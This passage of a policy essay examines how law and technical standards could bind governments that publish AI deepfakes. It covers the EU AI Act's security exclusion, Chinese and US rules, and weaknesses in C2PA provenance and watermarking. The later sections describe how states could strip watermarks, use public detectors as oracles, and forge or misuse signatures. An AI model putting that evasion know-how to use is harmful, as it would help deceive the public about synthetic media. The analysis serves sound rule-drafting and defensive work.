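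The Act also covers deployers outside the Union when people in the Union use the output. It applies to these deployers only if they foresee that use, and the guidelines treat posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as enough. Under the guidelines, the Act does not bind a foreign deployer whose content reaches the Union through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

Article 2(3) then removes a large area. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, its exclusion for "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity. The word describes the purpose, so an army's recruitment videos are not exempt merely because an army makes them, while a private contractor working on a purely military task is. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, works through the mixed cases:

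- If an army uses its own military system for a civilian or policing purpose, even temporarily, that use comes under the Act.
- If a company sells one system for both security and civilian purposes, the company must comply with the Act.
- If an army uses an ordinary commercial system for defence, the Act does not cover that use, although the company's own duties remain.

The boundary of "national security" is less clear. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* uses the EU Court of Justice's definition, under which national security means protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise a country. Road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it, and the EU's own police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex,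 fall under the Act. A ministry could still present almost any reply to foreign propaganda as protection against destabilisation. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, explains how the court tries to separate national security from public security. A threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns a general and permanent risk of disturbance. Under that test, a permanent counter-messaging programme would be hard to defend as national security, but a response to a particular propaganda operation in the week before a vote would be easier.

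Vogiatzoglou also argues that the exclusion is too wide to be lawful. In a 2020 case, *La Quadrature du Net*, the court held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity, and that EU rules apply once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law governs. The AI Act's exclusion, however, extends to private bodies. If a court accepted this argument, a ministry working through a contractor might lose its exemption. But nobody has tested the argument, and because the 2020 case depended on an older privacy directive, judges could decide that legislators were free to give a new law a narrower reach.

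Article 50's own exceptions for fighting crime apply to any public authority, not only the police, that the law authorises to use AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute offences. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances of that use and protect other people's rights, but it need not name particular AI systems. The guidelines' examples include an AI agent that talks to suspects undercover and an AI-written police warning of a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review. The undercover agent needs concealment to work, but the warning would lose little from a label, so a careful drafter would limit the exception to cases where disclosure would defeat the investigation.

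AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, so a spell-check does not count. Any substantial AI edit after the sign-off cancels the exemption. The publisher should also make the responsible person or organization's name and contact details easy to find. The guidelines' examples include AI-generated safety warnings that an official has approved. A ministry's press office can therefore publish AI-written statements without labels if its officials review them in this way, but it must still label deepfake images, sound and video.

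A covert website with an invented editor would fail the test of editorial responsibility, but an honest publisher deceived by a covert operation might pass it. If a European magazine's editor had checked the facts in one of the Bogus Bylines articles and published it, the magazine would not have had to label the article, and readers would not have known that the journalist did not exist.

### Who could fine a ministry

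The maximum fine of €15 million formally applies to public and private bodies alike, but Article 99(8) (*Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets each member state decide how far its regulators can fine its own public authorities. A state may read this as permission to rule out such fines. The EU's data protection regulation contains a similar clause, and Germany used it to bar fines against most public bodies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, can fine the Union's own institutions up to €750,000, a twentieth of the cap for others.

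Germany's law implementing the AI Act shows how a government can supervise itself. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, July 2026) makes the Federal Network Agency the default enforcer, but each state's law decides who supervises AI use by that state's public bodies. If the agency suspects that a federal finance authority has broken the Act in administering taxes, it may act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If they do not agree by a deadline the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case. The clause covers only tax work and one public pension institution, so it would not protect a defence ministry's video. But the same clause in a rule on propaganda would let the accused part of government decide its own case.

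Some countries may have no enforcer to approach. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found in April that only a few member states had designated authorities to enforce the Act, and only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, refers in its preamble to delays in setting up national governance.

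Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can still complain to a market surveillance authority, and member states can provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. These measures may work better against a ministry than fines, which mostly move money from one public budget to another. The opposition and the press can use a published finding that the ministry deceived citizens.

### The same deepfake from two publishers

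Suppose a video shows a general in a foreign war admitting that his troops are deserting, though he never said it. A European defence ministry makes the video with a commercial generator and publishes it without a label, and a foreign intelligence service does the same.

If the ministry sends the video only to enemy soldiers, the purpose is exclusively military and the Act does not apply. If it also posts the video on its own channel to win support at home for a larger defence budget, it is using AI for another purpose and must label the video. The case is harder if the ministry posts the video on a public site through a false account, aiming at enemy soldiers but knowing that its own citizens will watch it too. The exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on purpose and does not mention the audience, so the ministry could argue that domestic viewers were a side effect. That argument would probably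 succeed, partly because the ministry holds most of the evidence about its own purpose.

The foreign service is also a deployer under the Act, because it could foresee that people in the Union would watch the video. It might claim the same exclusion, since the text does not limit the exclusion to member states and one sentence deals with systems outside the Union whose output people use in the Union for security purposes. Recital 24 supports a narrower reading because it justifies the exclusion by the member states' responsibility for their own security and by the Union's common defence policy. Even if a regulator could prove who posted the video, it would face state immunity, the rule of international law that generally protects states from foreign courts when they act as governments.

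If a foreign service hires an advertising firm in Paris and lets the firm decide how to use AI, the firm is a deployer that French regulators can reach, although it could also try to claim the security exclusion. If the service directs the work closely, the service is probably the deployer under the guidelines, so closer control may shield the firm.

In both cases, the company that sells the generator in the Union must still mark the video. Data protection law may also apply, because the general is an identifiable living person. That law has its own exclusion for national security, but Vogiatzoglou reads the court as limiting it to purely governmental activity.

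The law may therefore require more of the foreign service than of the ministry. But only the ministry answers to a parliament, auditors and courts at home, so better wording can change its conduct far more than the foreign service's.

### China's labelling measures

China's labelling rules of September 2025 bind more parties than the European rules do. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with three other state bodies. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes the duties at each stage of the supply chain. Providers must put hidden metadata in every AI-made file and a visible label on content that might confuse the public. App stores must check that the apps they carry comply. Platforms must look for AI content and label it, even if they only suspect it is AI-made, and users must declare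 AI content when they post it.

As written, the rules treat a state newspaper that posts an AI video on a Chinese platform like any other user, and they ban any organisation or individual from maliciously removing labels. But the CAC is also an office of the Communist Party's Central Committee. If it enforced the rules against party propaganda, it would be disciplining its own superiors or their colleagues. The broadcasting regulator, which also issued the rules, runs annual competitions for AI-made content. The enforcement that OCPL describes concerns companies, platforms and individual users.

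The measures barely affect content made for audiences abroad. OCPL reports that ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 does not have to comply and produces video without a watermark by default. An operator who used it to make a video for X, a platform outside the CAC's supervision, would probably break no Chinese labelling rule. Even a domestic service may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the service keeps a log for at least six months. The hidden metadata must stay in the file, but a screenshot removes it. These rules would not hinder the China-linked campaigns that Hanhijärvi documented. The gap also affects China's own internet, because Chinese users can reach Seedance through a VPN and post the unmarked video at home.

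Ten months of enforcement gave mixed results even against private parties. Some companies sell the right to unlabelled output. Dreamina, another ByteDance service, puts visible watermarks on free users' output but not on paying users'. One CAC campaign reportedly removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, or about 16,000 a day. People upload more than 130 million videos a day to the Chinese internet. Qian still found many unlabelled AI videos on two large platforms in June. Commercial detectors caught 91% of fully AI-made images but only 55% of real images partly altered by AI, and platforms also wrongly flagged human writers and artists. Rednote, a social network, was stricter than the state required and handled more than 800,000 AI-run accounts in four months. OCPL attributes this to Rednote's business, which depends on users believing that they are talking to people.

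### What American law lets a government tell its own public

The altered image that the White House defended as a meme was an arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a lawyer whom federal agents had detained after a protest in a Minnesota church. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had already posted a version in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The version that the White House posted on X on 22 January 2026 had been altered, probably with AI, to show her weeping. American law has limited government propaganda for decades, but none of the main limits clearly covers this picture.

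The oldest is a line that Congress has put in annual spending laws since the early 1950s, which bars agencies from spending money on domestic "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, reads this as banning self-promotion, purely partisan material and covert propaganda. It considers propaganda covert if the agency hid its role from the audience. In 2005 it found that the Education Department had broken the ban by paying the commentator Armstrong Williams to praise an education law without telling his audience. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had also broken the ban, by using a tool that posted its message from many supporters' accounts at once. The supporters' followers could not tell that the agency had written it.

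The White House posted the altered photograph under its own name, so it did not hide who was speaking. The GAO's rulings also do not bind the executive. Although the GAO disagreed, the Justice Department told agencies in 2005 that they could distribute news-style videos without naming the government as the source, as long as the videos informed viewers without arguing for a position.

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 is better known and narrower. It authorised the State Department to inform foreign audiences about the United States, and later amendments kept that material from domestic audiences. Congress relaxed this in 2012, so Americans can now obtain the government's foreign broadcasts. The State Department and the broadcasting agency still may not spend money to influence public opinion in the United States, although critics often describe the change as legalising domestic propaganda. The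 restriction has never covered the White House, and the 2012 law explicitly applies only to those two agencies.

Separate statutes bar the Pentagon from unauthorised domestic propaganda and bar covert action intended to influence American politics, opinion or media. All of these laws protect audiences at home, so the rules on domestic propaganda did not protect the Filipinos whom the Pentagon targeted in its campaign against Chinese vaccines.

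European law has the reverse gap. An EU government that published an altered arrest photograph would have to label it, since the photograph depicts a real person and would look authentic. A defence of satire would probably fail, because the guidelines give priority to the informative character of mixed content, and a post announcing an arrest is informative. The crime exception would not apply either, because making a suspect appear to cry does not help to investigate or prosecute anyone. But Article 50 would not have covered the payments to Williams, since no AI was involved. A government that wants to bind itself needs both a duty to identify itself when it speaks to its public and a duty to label synthetic media that it publishes under its own name.

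### Reviewing deepfakes inside government

Some researchers would rather control official deepfakes through a review before release. In a 2023 Brookings Institution report, Daniel Byman and colleagues proposed a "Deepfakes Equities Process" for the United States, modelled on the process by which American agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a security flaw or keep it secret for spying. An agency that wanted to release a deepfake would have to make its case to officials from other agencies, who would weigh the operation's benefits against its harm to everyone else. Byman and other co-authors later suggested questions for such a review, including who would see the deepfake, whom it could harm, whether it would be lawful and whether anyone could trace it to the government.

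The process would include diplomats, who might have objected to a campaign that told an ally's citizens to distrust vaccines. But the question about tracing can push reviewers toward the wrong decision. A fake that nobody can trace does less damage to the government's credibility, so it looks safer to approve, although the people it deceives are no better off. The reviewers also all work for the same government, and outsiders could not tell whether agencies brought their cases to the review. The process would work better as a step before an outside check than as a substitute for one.

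### Should security work be exempt?

The best argument for an exemption comes from war. The law of armed conflict permits ruses, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys and misinformation as examples. Decoys would not work if they had to be labelled. This argument justifies deceiving enemy forces in an armed conflict, but it covers few of the documented influence operations, most of which targeted civilians.

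Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, consider two further grounds for the exclusion. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and national law may already contain safeguards, such as the Dutch requirement that intelligence services use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. They find the first weaker than it looks, because the Court of Justice has held that a security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The treaties therefore did not oblige legislators to write the exclusion. The second is a better reason to exclude intelligence analysis than propaganda, because accurate data protects people from false suspicion but does not help the public recognise a fake video.

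Secrecy is a common reason for exempting security agencies from regulation, and it has some merit for duties to register a system or open it to inspectors. But a label reveals only that AI made the content, so an honest agency loses little by labelling, and the exemption in Article 50 mainly protects the ability to deceive.

Supporters of an exemption can reply that hostile states will not label anything, and that a democracy that labels its own material gives up a weapon. The evidence suggests that such campaigns achieve little in peacetime, since neither the pro-Western accounts nor PRISONBREAK, apart from its prison video, drew much real engagement. Exposure damages the government responsible, as the Pentagon learned in the Philippines, and helps hostile governments dismiss genuine footage as another Western fake. Evidence that a covert peacetime campaign had prevented serious harm would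 strengthen the case for an exemption, but governments rarely publish such evidence, which is a reason to let a trusted outsider see it.

A broad exemption also tends to expand. Constantino and van der Linden note that national security has no uniform meaning and sometimes includes police intelligence units. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus scandal, in which governments invoked national security while using spyware, as a sign of how broadly the claim can be applied. On balance, there is a strong case for exempting deception of enemy forces but a weak one for a blanket exemption.

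### Three ways to draft the exemption

| Draft | Deceiving enemy forces in war | Covert campaign abroad in peacetime | Fake shown to the state's own voters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Needs a label | Needs a label | Needs a label | Governments will reject it or break it in secret |
| Narrow exemption with a log and later review | Allowed if logged | Allowed if authorised and logged | Depends on the grounds listed | Reviewers see only what the agency records |
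| Exemption that never covers the state's own public or elections | Allowed | Allowed, except around elections | Needs a label | Content aimed abroad also reaches people at home |

A rule with no exemption is the easiest to enforce, because an investigator only has to show that the state published an unlabelled deepfake. It would also ban otherwise lawful ruses of war, and few defence ministries would accept that. A draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention instead exempted only "essential" national security interests. Constantino and van der Linden point out that this shifts the dispute to what counts as "essential".

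A later reviewer can apply a logging requirement more reliably than a rule that depends on an adjective. Before publication, a named official would record the purpose, the intended audience, an end date and a digital fingerprint of the file. An independent body would examine the entries after a fixed period and publish how many there were. If investigators traced a deepfake to the ministry and found no matching entry, the missing entry would itself be a breach, without any need to prove the ministry's intent. China's rules already require a log when a service supplies AI content without a visible label, but the six-month retention period is too short for a review that may have to wait until an operation or an election is over.

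American law requires the president to approve each covert action in writing and report it to the congressional intelligence committees, and it bans covert action to influence the public at home. But the legal definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities, and in 2019 Congress confirmed that these include clandestine military operations in the information environment. The military can therefore run a campaign that would need the president's written approval if the CIA ran it. A drafter of AI rules should define any exemption by what the state does, so that moving an operation to another agency does not change which rule applies.

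A ban on deceiving only the state's own public is weak because content crosses borders. The Commission's guidelines already contain a usable test, since they bind foreign deployers who foresee that people in the Union will see their content. If that test applied to the state's own agencies, they would have to label almost anything they posted openly online, while material sent directly to a military target would stay exempt. Protecting elections abroad as well as at home would restrict intelligence services more, but it would let the government condemn foreign interference without defending its own.

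The log and the ban work best together. A clause might read:

> The duty to label does not apply to a specific deception of enemy forces in an armed conflict if a minister has authorised it in writing before publication and has entered it in the log. This exemption never covers content that the authority foresees will reach this state's public, or content about an election in any state.

The clause allows no covert deepfakes in peacetime. A government that wanted to keep that option could add a second ground, with approval from a judge or a parliamentary committee before each use. Either way, the reviewers would need the power to demand files from the ministry, and the ministry should not be able to take cases away from them. Germany's finance ministry has that power. A signature also gives a parliament a named person to question, which matters where no one can legally fine the ministry.

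## Provenance and marking standards that a state can evade or forge

A ministry that promises to sign its videos, or an AI company that must mark its output, needs a technical method that outsiders can check. The main methods are signed provenance records, watermarks hidden in the content, and fingerprints kept in a database. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, predicts that nation states will be able to undermine all three. Rule-writers therefore need to know how each method works and how much effort a state would need to defeat it.

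### How Content Credentials work

For each photo, a camera that supports Content Credentials writes a *manifest*, a block of statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time and whether AI was involved. The manifest includes a *hash* of the image, a short string calculated from the file's bytes that changes if any byte changes. This ties the manifest to that one image. The camera then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the device.

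Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The camera supplies that key in a *certificate*, a file in which a certifier vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer. A *trust list* names the certifiers whose certificates the checking software accepts. The official list belongs to the C2PA coalition, whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. If someone later crops the photograph, the editing program can add a manifest that records the crop.

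When a reader opens the photograph, the reader's software takes these steps:

1. It looks for a manifest in the file.
2. It uses the public key to check that nobody has changed the manifest since the signer signed it.
3. It checks that the certificate comes from a certifier on the trust list.
4. It computes the hash of the image again and compares it with the hash in the manifest.

The standard leaves one more check optional, which is to ask whether the certifier has since revoked the certificate.

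If every step succeeds, the reader knows that someone with that key signed this file, but the statements in the manifest may still be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest claiming human authorship can be cryptographically valid even if an AI model made the pixels.

The hash also fails without any tampering, because saving the image in another format or compressing it changes the bytes even though the picture looks the same. Signing is also voluntary, and screenshots and most uploads strip the manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes a manifest as evidence when present, but its absence as no evidence either way. Metadata may survive more often in audio. Villegas Bravo (2024), in *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, observes that people usually share the original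 audio file to preserve its quality, which keeps the metadata in place.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark can survive even when metadata is lost. An encoder slightly changes the pixels or sound in ways people don't notice, and a decoder can find the pattern later, often even from a screenshot. The watermark usually carries an identifier that software can use to look up a stored copy of the original manifest.

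To fingerprint a file, the provider computes a "soft" hash, which stays the same or nearly the same after small edits, and keeps it in a database. Because the fingerprint isn't in the file, nobody can strip it out, but a heavy edit can prevent a match and two different images can produce the same fingerprint.

Microsoft's researchers considered an image that a company generates and signs in a secure data centre, with all three methods linked. They found 60 possible combinations of results, of which only 20 gave high confidence. In those 20, either the file still has a valid manifest or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Both cases need a matching hash, so a platform that recompresses pictures on upload turns a high-confidence result into a weak one. They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and that forensic investigators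 get access to the rest. Under that policy, a reader would often see no provenance information on a genuine photograph in a social media feed.

Text is harder to mark. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* notes that paraphrasing can remove the pattern and that an attacker can imitate it in text that no AI wrote. It proposes that platforms also show readers where else on the internet the same words appear. This would need no cooperation from the operator, and it would probably have exposed the Burke Institute, whose site consisted mostly of copied articles. It would not have caught the original articles from Iran's invented journalists.

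### What signatories of the EU Code commit to

The AI Act requires providers to mark their output but does not specify a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in June, offers a voluntary way to comply. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the section on providers and 192 for the section on deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section. ByteDance, Alibaba and xAI are not on the list, although the law binds any provider that sells in the Union. Some public bodies signed, including the National Bank of Romania and Barcelona's provincial council, but no national ministry did.

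| Subject | What a provider that signs commits to | What a hostile state can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Images, sound, video and document files | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark | The commitment covers only the signatory's own systems |
| Plain text | A watermark, except in very short text | Paraphrasing weakens or removes it |
| Existing marks | Best efforts to keep metadata on files that users upload, and terms of use that forbid tampering | A covert operator can ignore the terms |
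| Detection | A tool that is normally free, with unlimited access for media, researchers and authorities | An attacker can use the tool to test altered files |
| Robustness | Tests against compression, screenshots, cropping and deliberate attacks | The Code sets no minimum score |
| Open-source systems | Documentation that alerts users to the practice of leaving metadata intact | Whoever runs the system can ignore the advice |
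| Compatibility between detectors | A working solution by 2 February 2027 | Until then, a viewer may have to try each company's tool |

The Code does not name a standard for the signed metadata, but according to IPTC (2026), the standards body for news media, C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's criteria. Flaws in C2PA therefore weaken companies' compliance with European law.

Under the Code, fingerprinting and logging are optional, and neither is sufficient alone. They may deserve more weight in rules meant to catch a state, because an operator who uses a commercial generator can strip the metadata and attack the watermark but cannot edit a record on the company's server. That record could connect a viral video to the account that made it. Logging also creates a store of everyone's output that a government might demand, so the Code limits logs to outputs and requires short retention.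 A rule-writer who wants this evidence could require companies to keep only fingerprints, for long enough to cover an election and the investigation after it.

### How a state can get around the standards

The easiest way to evade marking is to use a model that leaves no mark. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without the marking step. A state can also build its own model. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models when it commented on a draft of the Code, but the final text still requires little of them.

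The fallback is software that looks for signs of AI without relying on a mark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* estimates that good proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody has altered the output to fool them. It cites research putting the precision of off-the-shelf tools below 70% on hard test sets. As detectors improve, people will also trust their remaining mistakes more. The Code's drafters judged such detection too immature to count towards compliance.

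A state that uses commercial generators can remove the marks they add. Taking a screenshot removes the metadata. The winning entry in a watermark removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, a major AI conference, erased invisible image watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and other researchers have done much the same with audio. In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker can remove any strong watermark without knowing its key, if the attacker can judge the quality of an output and make small random changes that usually preserve that quality.

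Public detectors make watermarks easier to remove. An attacker can alter a file, submit it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark, which security researchers call an oracle attack. Microsoft's study recommends extra safeguards before companies open watermark detectors to the public, while the Code requires public access wherever the public may see the content. The Code encourages limits on the number of requests but promises unlimited access to journalists, researchers and police forces. The operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists, so a provider would have to check credentials carefully. A police force with unlimited access may also work for the violating state.

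A state can use marks to discredit real footage. Suppose an official takes a soldier's photograph of a burnt village and uses an AI editor to remove a pebble from it. The editor correctly signs and watermarks the result as AI-edited. A checking tool that reads only the watermark then reports that AI generated or altered the picture, and the government cites the report to discredit the photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests that tools display the original image and the region that changed, so a viewer could see that only the pebble was removed. It also notes that people increasingly use the results of AI detection to dismiss authentic content, and cites Mahsa Alimardani's reporting on Iran.

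The two layers can also contradict each other. An image might have a valid manifest that lists a human as its creator and a watermark that marks it as AI-generated. Software that checks only one layer would miss the conflict. Rule-writers could require tools to check both and report any conflict.

#### False signatures

Forging a signature takes more work, but C2PA's current weaknesses make it easier than it should be. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed C2PA's specifications, checking software and product certification programme. The team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They used a mathematical model of the protocol to search for attacks and tried attacks on real files. C2PA claims that conforming software will detect tampering with a manifest and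 with most of the file, but the team found that it did not reliably detect either.

Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another conforming tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. A state that stole a camera's key could exploit the same gap in how tools handle revoked certificates.

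A timestamp service can certify when someone signed a file, but nothing in the signed data refers to that timestamp, so the researchers could replace it without the software detecting the change. They also changed the location on photographs from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which the phone had left outside the protected part of the file so that users could remove it for privacy. The certification programme relied mostly on companies' self-reports and did not examine their source code.

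Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence, but Microsoft's study treats a valid manifest as the best available basis for high confidence. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, but the two positions differ less than they appear to, because its study assumes secure signing and up-to-date trust lists. The tests show that existing tools often fail to meet such conditions. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specifications, from January 2026, adopted some of the proposed fixes. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

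A state can often get a signature without breaking the cryptography. It can set up a company that applies for a certificate, or order a firm in its territory to sign. The signing device also matters, because the owner of an ordinary PC can modify any program on it, including the one that signs, while a modern phone protects its signing software from its owner much better.

Finally, a state can publish real footage with a false caption, such as an old explosion presented as last night's attack. No AI was involved, so there is nothing to mark, and every signature stays valid. A signed date and place could expose the lie, but the researchers managed to alter those details.

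### What a missing label tells a viewer

When a rule gets most synthetic content labelled, people have more reason to trust content without labels. In an invented example, a viewer might come across 1,000 items, 200 of them synthetic, and platforms label 180 of the synthetic items and none of the real ones. That leaves 820 unlabelled items, 20 of them synthetic. Labelling has lowered the chance that an unlabelled item is synthetic from 20% to about 2.4%. A covert operator whose video escapes the label therefore gains credibility from the labelling of other synthetic content.

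The general formula is *p*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *pc*), where *p* is the share of all items that are synthetic and *c* is the share of synthetic items that have a label. With *p* at 20%, the figures are:

| Synthetic items with a label | Unlabelled synthetic items | All unlabelled items | Chance that an unlabelled item is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| 25% | 150 | 950 | 15.8% |
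| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11.1% |
| 58% | 84 | 884 | 9.5% |
| 75% | 50 | 850 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 2 | 802 | 0.2% |

The 58% row uses the labelling coverage that *Drowning in AI Slop* found on real platforms. At that level, the operator gains much less than at 90%. Better labelling protects people from ordinary fakes but makes each unlabelled fake more believable.

Higher coverage has the opposite effect for an investigator. Suppose 10 of the 200 synthetic items came from a covert operation and none of the 10 has a label. Before labelling, a synthetic item that the investigator detected had a 5% chance of coming from the operation. At 90% coverage, only 20 synthetic items are unlabelled and 10 of them came from the operation, so the chance for an unlabelled item is 50%. This helps only if the investigator can detect the unlabelled fakes by other means.

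Labelling real items as synthetic mainly makes the labels less reliable. If platforms also mislabelled 40 of the 800 real items, the chance that an unlabelled item was synthetic would barely change, at 2.6%, but 40 of the 220 labelled items, or 18%, would be real. A government accused over genuine footage could cite that error rate.

In one condition of the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, three of the twelve images were labelled. A viewer who knew that half were AI-made should have gained about 17 points of confidence in an unlabelled image, because the chance that it was AI-made fell from 50% to 33%. The measured gain was about 2 points. The comparison is rough, because participants did not know the mix and were judging whether the event happened, but it suggests that real viewers do not calculate this way and that the operator gains far less than the table implies. The gain is hard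 to remove, though. According to the review of earlier work in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), unlabelled items gain credibility from warnings on other items even when researchers explain the labelling policy.

The same review describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and said that some were AI-written. The AI attribution reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Partial labelling on a social network creates this kind of mixture.

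Real pictures with false captions are a larger danger. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant judged 24 posts that combined a human-made or AI-made image with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on every AI image, and the last saw wrong labels on one-third of the posts.

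When a false claim came with an AI image, labels slightly raised the probability of correctly rejecting it, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims attached to human-made images, most of which had no label, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 and the control group scored 0.47, on a scale where zero means guessing.

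Half the claims were false whether or not the image had a label, so the label was no guide to whether a claim was true. Participants still judged claims by the label, even when a third of the posts were wrongly labelled. A state that puts a false caption on a real photograph therefore benefits from AI labels without breaking any marking rule. The effect was small, and a single survey cannot show how it would change over months of use.

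### Who decides which certifiers count

Signed provenance depends on the trust list, so whoever controls the list can decide whose footage looks authentic. C2PA launched its programme for certifying products and certifiers in 2025. The programme keeps governments out of daily decisions but leaves those decisions to companies that sell the products being certified. The largest of these companies are American, so the US government has more influence over them than other governments do.

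A public regulator would be more accountable but easier for a government to capture. Under the EU's system for electronic signatures, each member state supervises its own certifiers and publishes a list of the qualified ones, and the other member states recognise them. If provenance worked the same way, a single government that had captured its regulator could get a certifier approved whose signatures software across the Union would accept.

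A government that controls a listed certifier can issue its own intelligence service a new certificate in a newspaper's name. The government still cannot sign with the newspaper's existing key, which the newspaper keeps, but few readers would notice that the key had changed. It can also revoke the certificates of critical outlets, so software that checks for revocation flags their footage, and it can collect the identity of everyone who applies for a certificate.

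Website security offers a precedent because browsers also rely on trust lists. In 2015 Google discovered unauthorised certificates for its own sites. An Egyptian company had issued them under authority from CNNIC, the state body that runs China's internet registry. Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC but let existing ones work for a time, which penalised CNNIC without immediately breaking its honest customers' sites.

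A public log of every provenance certificate, like the one browsers now require for website certificates, would let a newspaper spot one that someone else had obtained in its name. The trust list could limit a government's certifier to that government's own bodies, so it could sign for its ministries but not for a foreign broadcaster. Removal from the list should follow published criteria, with reasons and an appeal, because a hostile government will also try to get honest certifiers removed. One shared list, run under those criteria by a board of news organisations, civil society groups and companies from several countries, seems the better compromise. Separate lists kept by several bodies would be harder for a government to capture, but software using different lists would give readers contradictory results.

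#### Revocation

A certifier can revoke a certificate, usually because someone has stolen the key, but this works only if the reader's software checks for revocation. C2PA made the check optional out of concern for privacy, and allows it only through a live query about the certificate. Whoever answers the query can learn that someone at a particular internet address is looking at that signer's material. In a country whose government runs the certifier, this could expose the readers of a banned newspaper. A downloadable list of all revoked certificates would let the software check privately on the reader's device. C2PA forbids such lists, although Golaszewski and colleagues argue that they protect privacy much better than live queries do. A rule that refers to C2PA should therefore require a revocation check that does not reveal what the reader is viewing.

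When a certifier revokes a stolen key, photographs that the owner signed before the theft should remain valid, but software needs a reliable timestamp to tell them from later forgeries. If attackers can replace timestamps, they could make a genuine photograph appear to have been signed after the theft.

Signatures on old material can also fail because certificates expire. The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed an image in a pilot programme, and the signature passed verification in January 2025. A year later common tools rejected it, though the file had not changed. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A government accused of faking an old video could dismiss a failed check by blaming an expired certificate, so an archive needs proof that the signature was valid when it was made.

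### Protecting journalists and dissidents who sign

A signature that identifies the signer can endanger the person who took the picture. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that the specifications let users redact some sensitive metadata and call for signing to be opt-in, but that the companies building the tools could override this guidance. Some users want creators' identities attached to their work permanently, while others do not want to be identified at all. WITNESS complained that the draft Code's clause on signed metadata had no privacy safeguards of its own and relied on data protection law, whose application to such metadata is disputed. The final text encourages signatories to leave out sensitive information and to keep any that is necessary in a separate field, but it still relies on data protection law for the limits.

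An organisation is usually the safest signer for sensitive footage. A dissident can send a video to a newsroom through a secure channel, and the newsroom can check it, remove the device details and location, and sign the result in its own name. Readers rely on the newsroom's reputation, and the published file contains nothing that identifies the source. The newsroom should keep the original offline or abroad, where the government cannot seize it.

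Someone who has to publish directly can use a device certificate that confirms the type of phone but not its owner. If the phone uses a new certificate for each picture, outsiders cannot use the certificates to link two pictures to one person. The certifier might still hold records that connect them, so it should collect as little as possible and operate outside the reach of the government concerned. Redaction also needs care, because the unprotected field that let Pixel users remove a location also let researchers insert a false one. The researchers propose adding another signature for each redaction.

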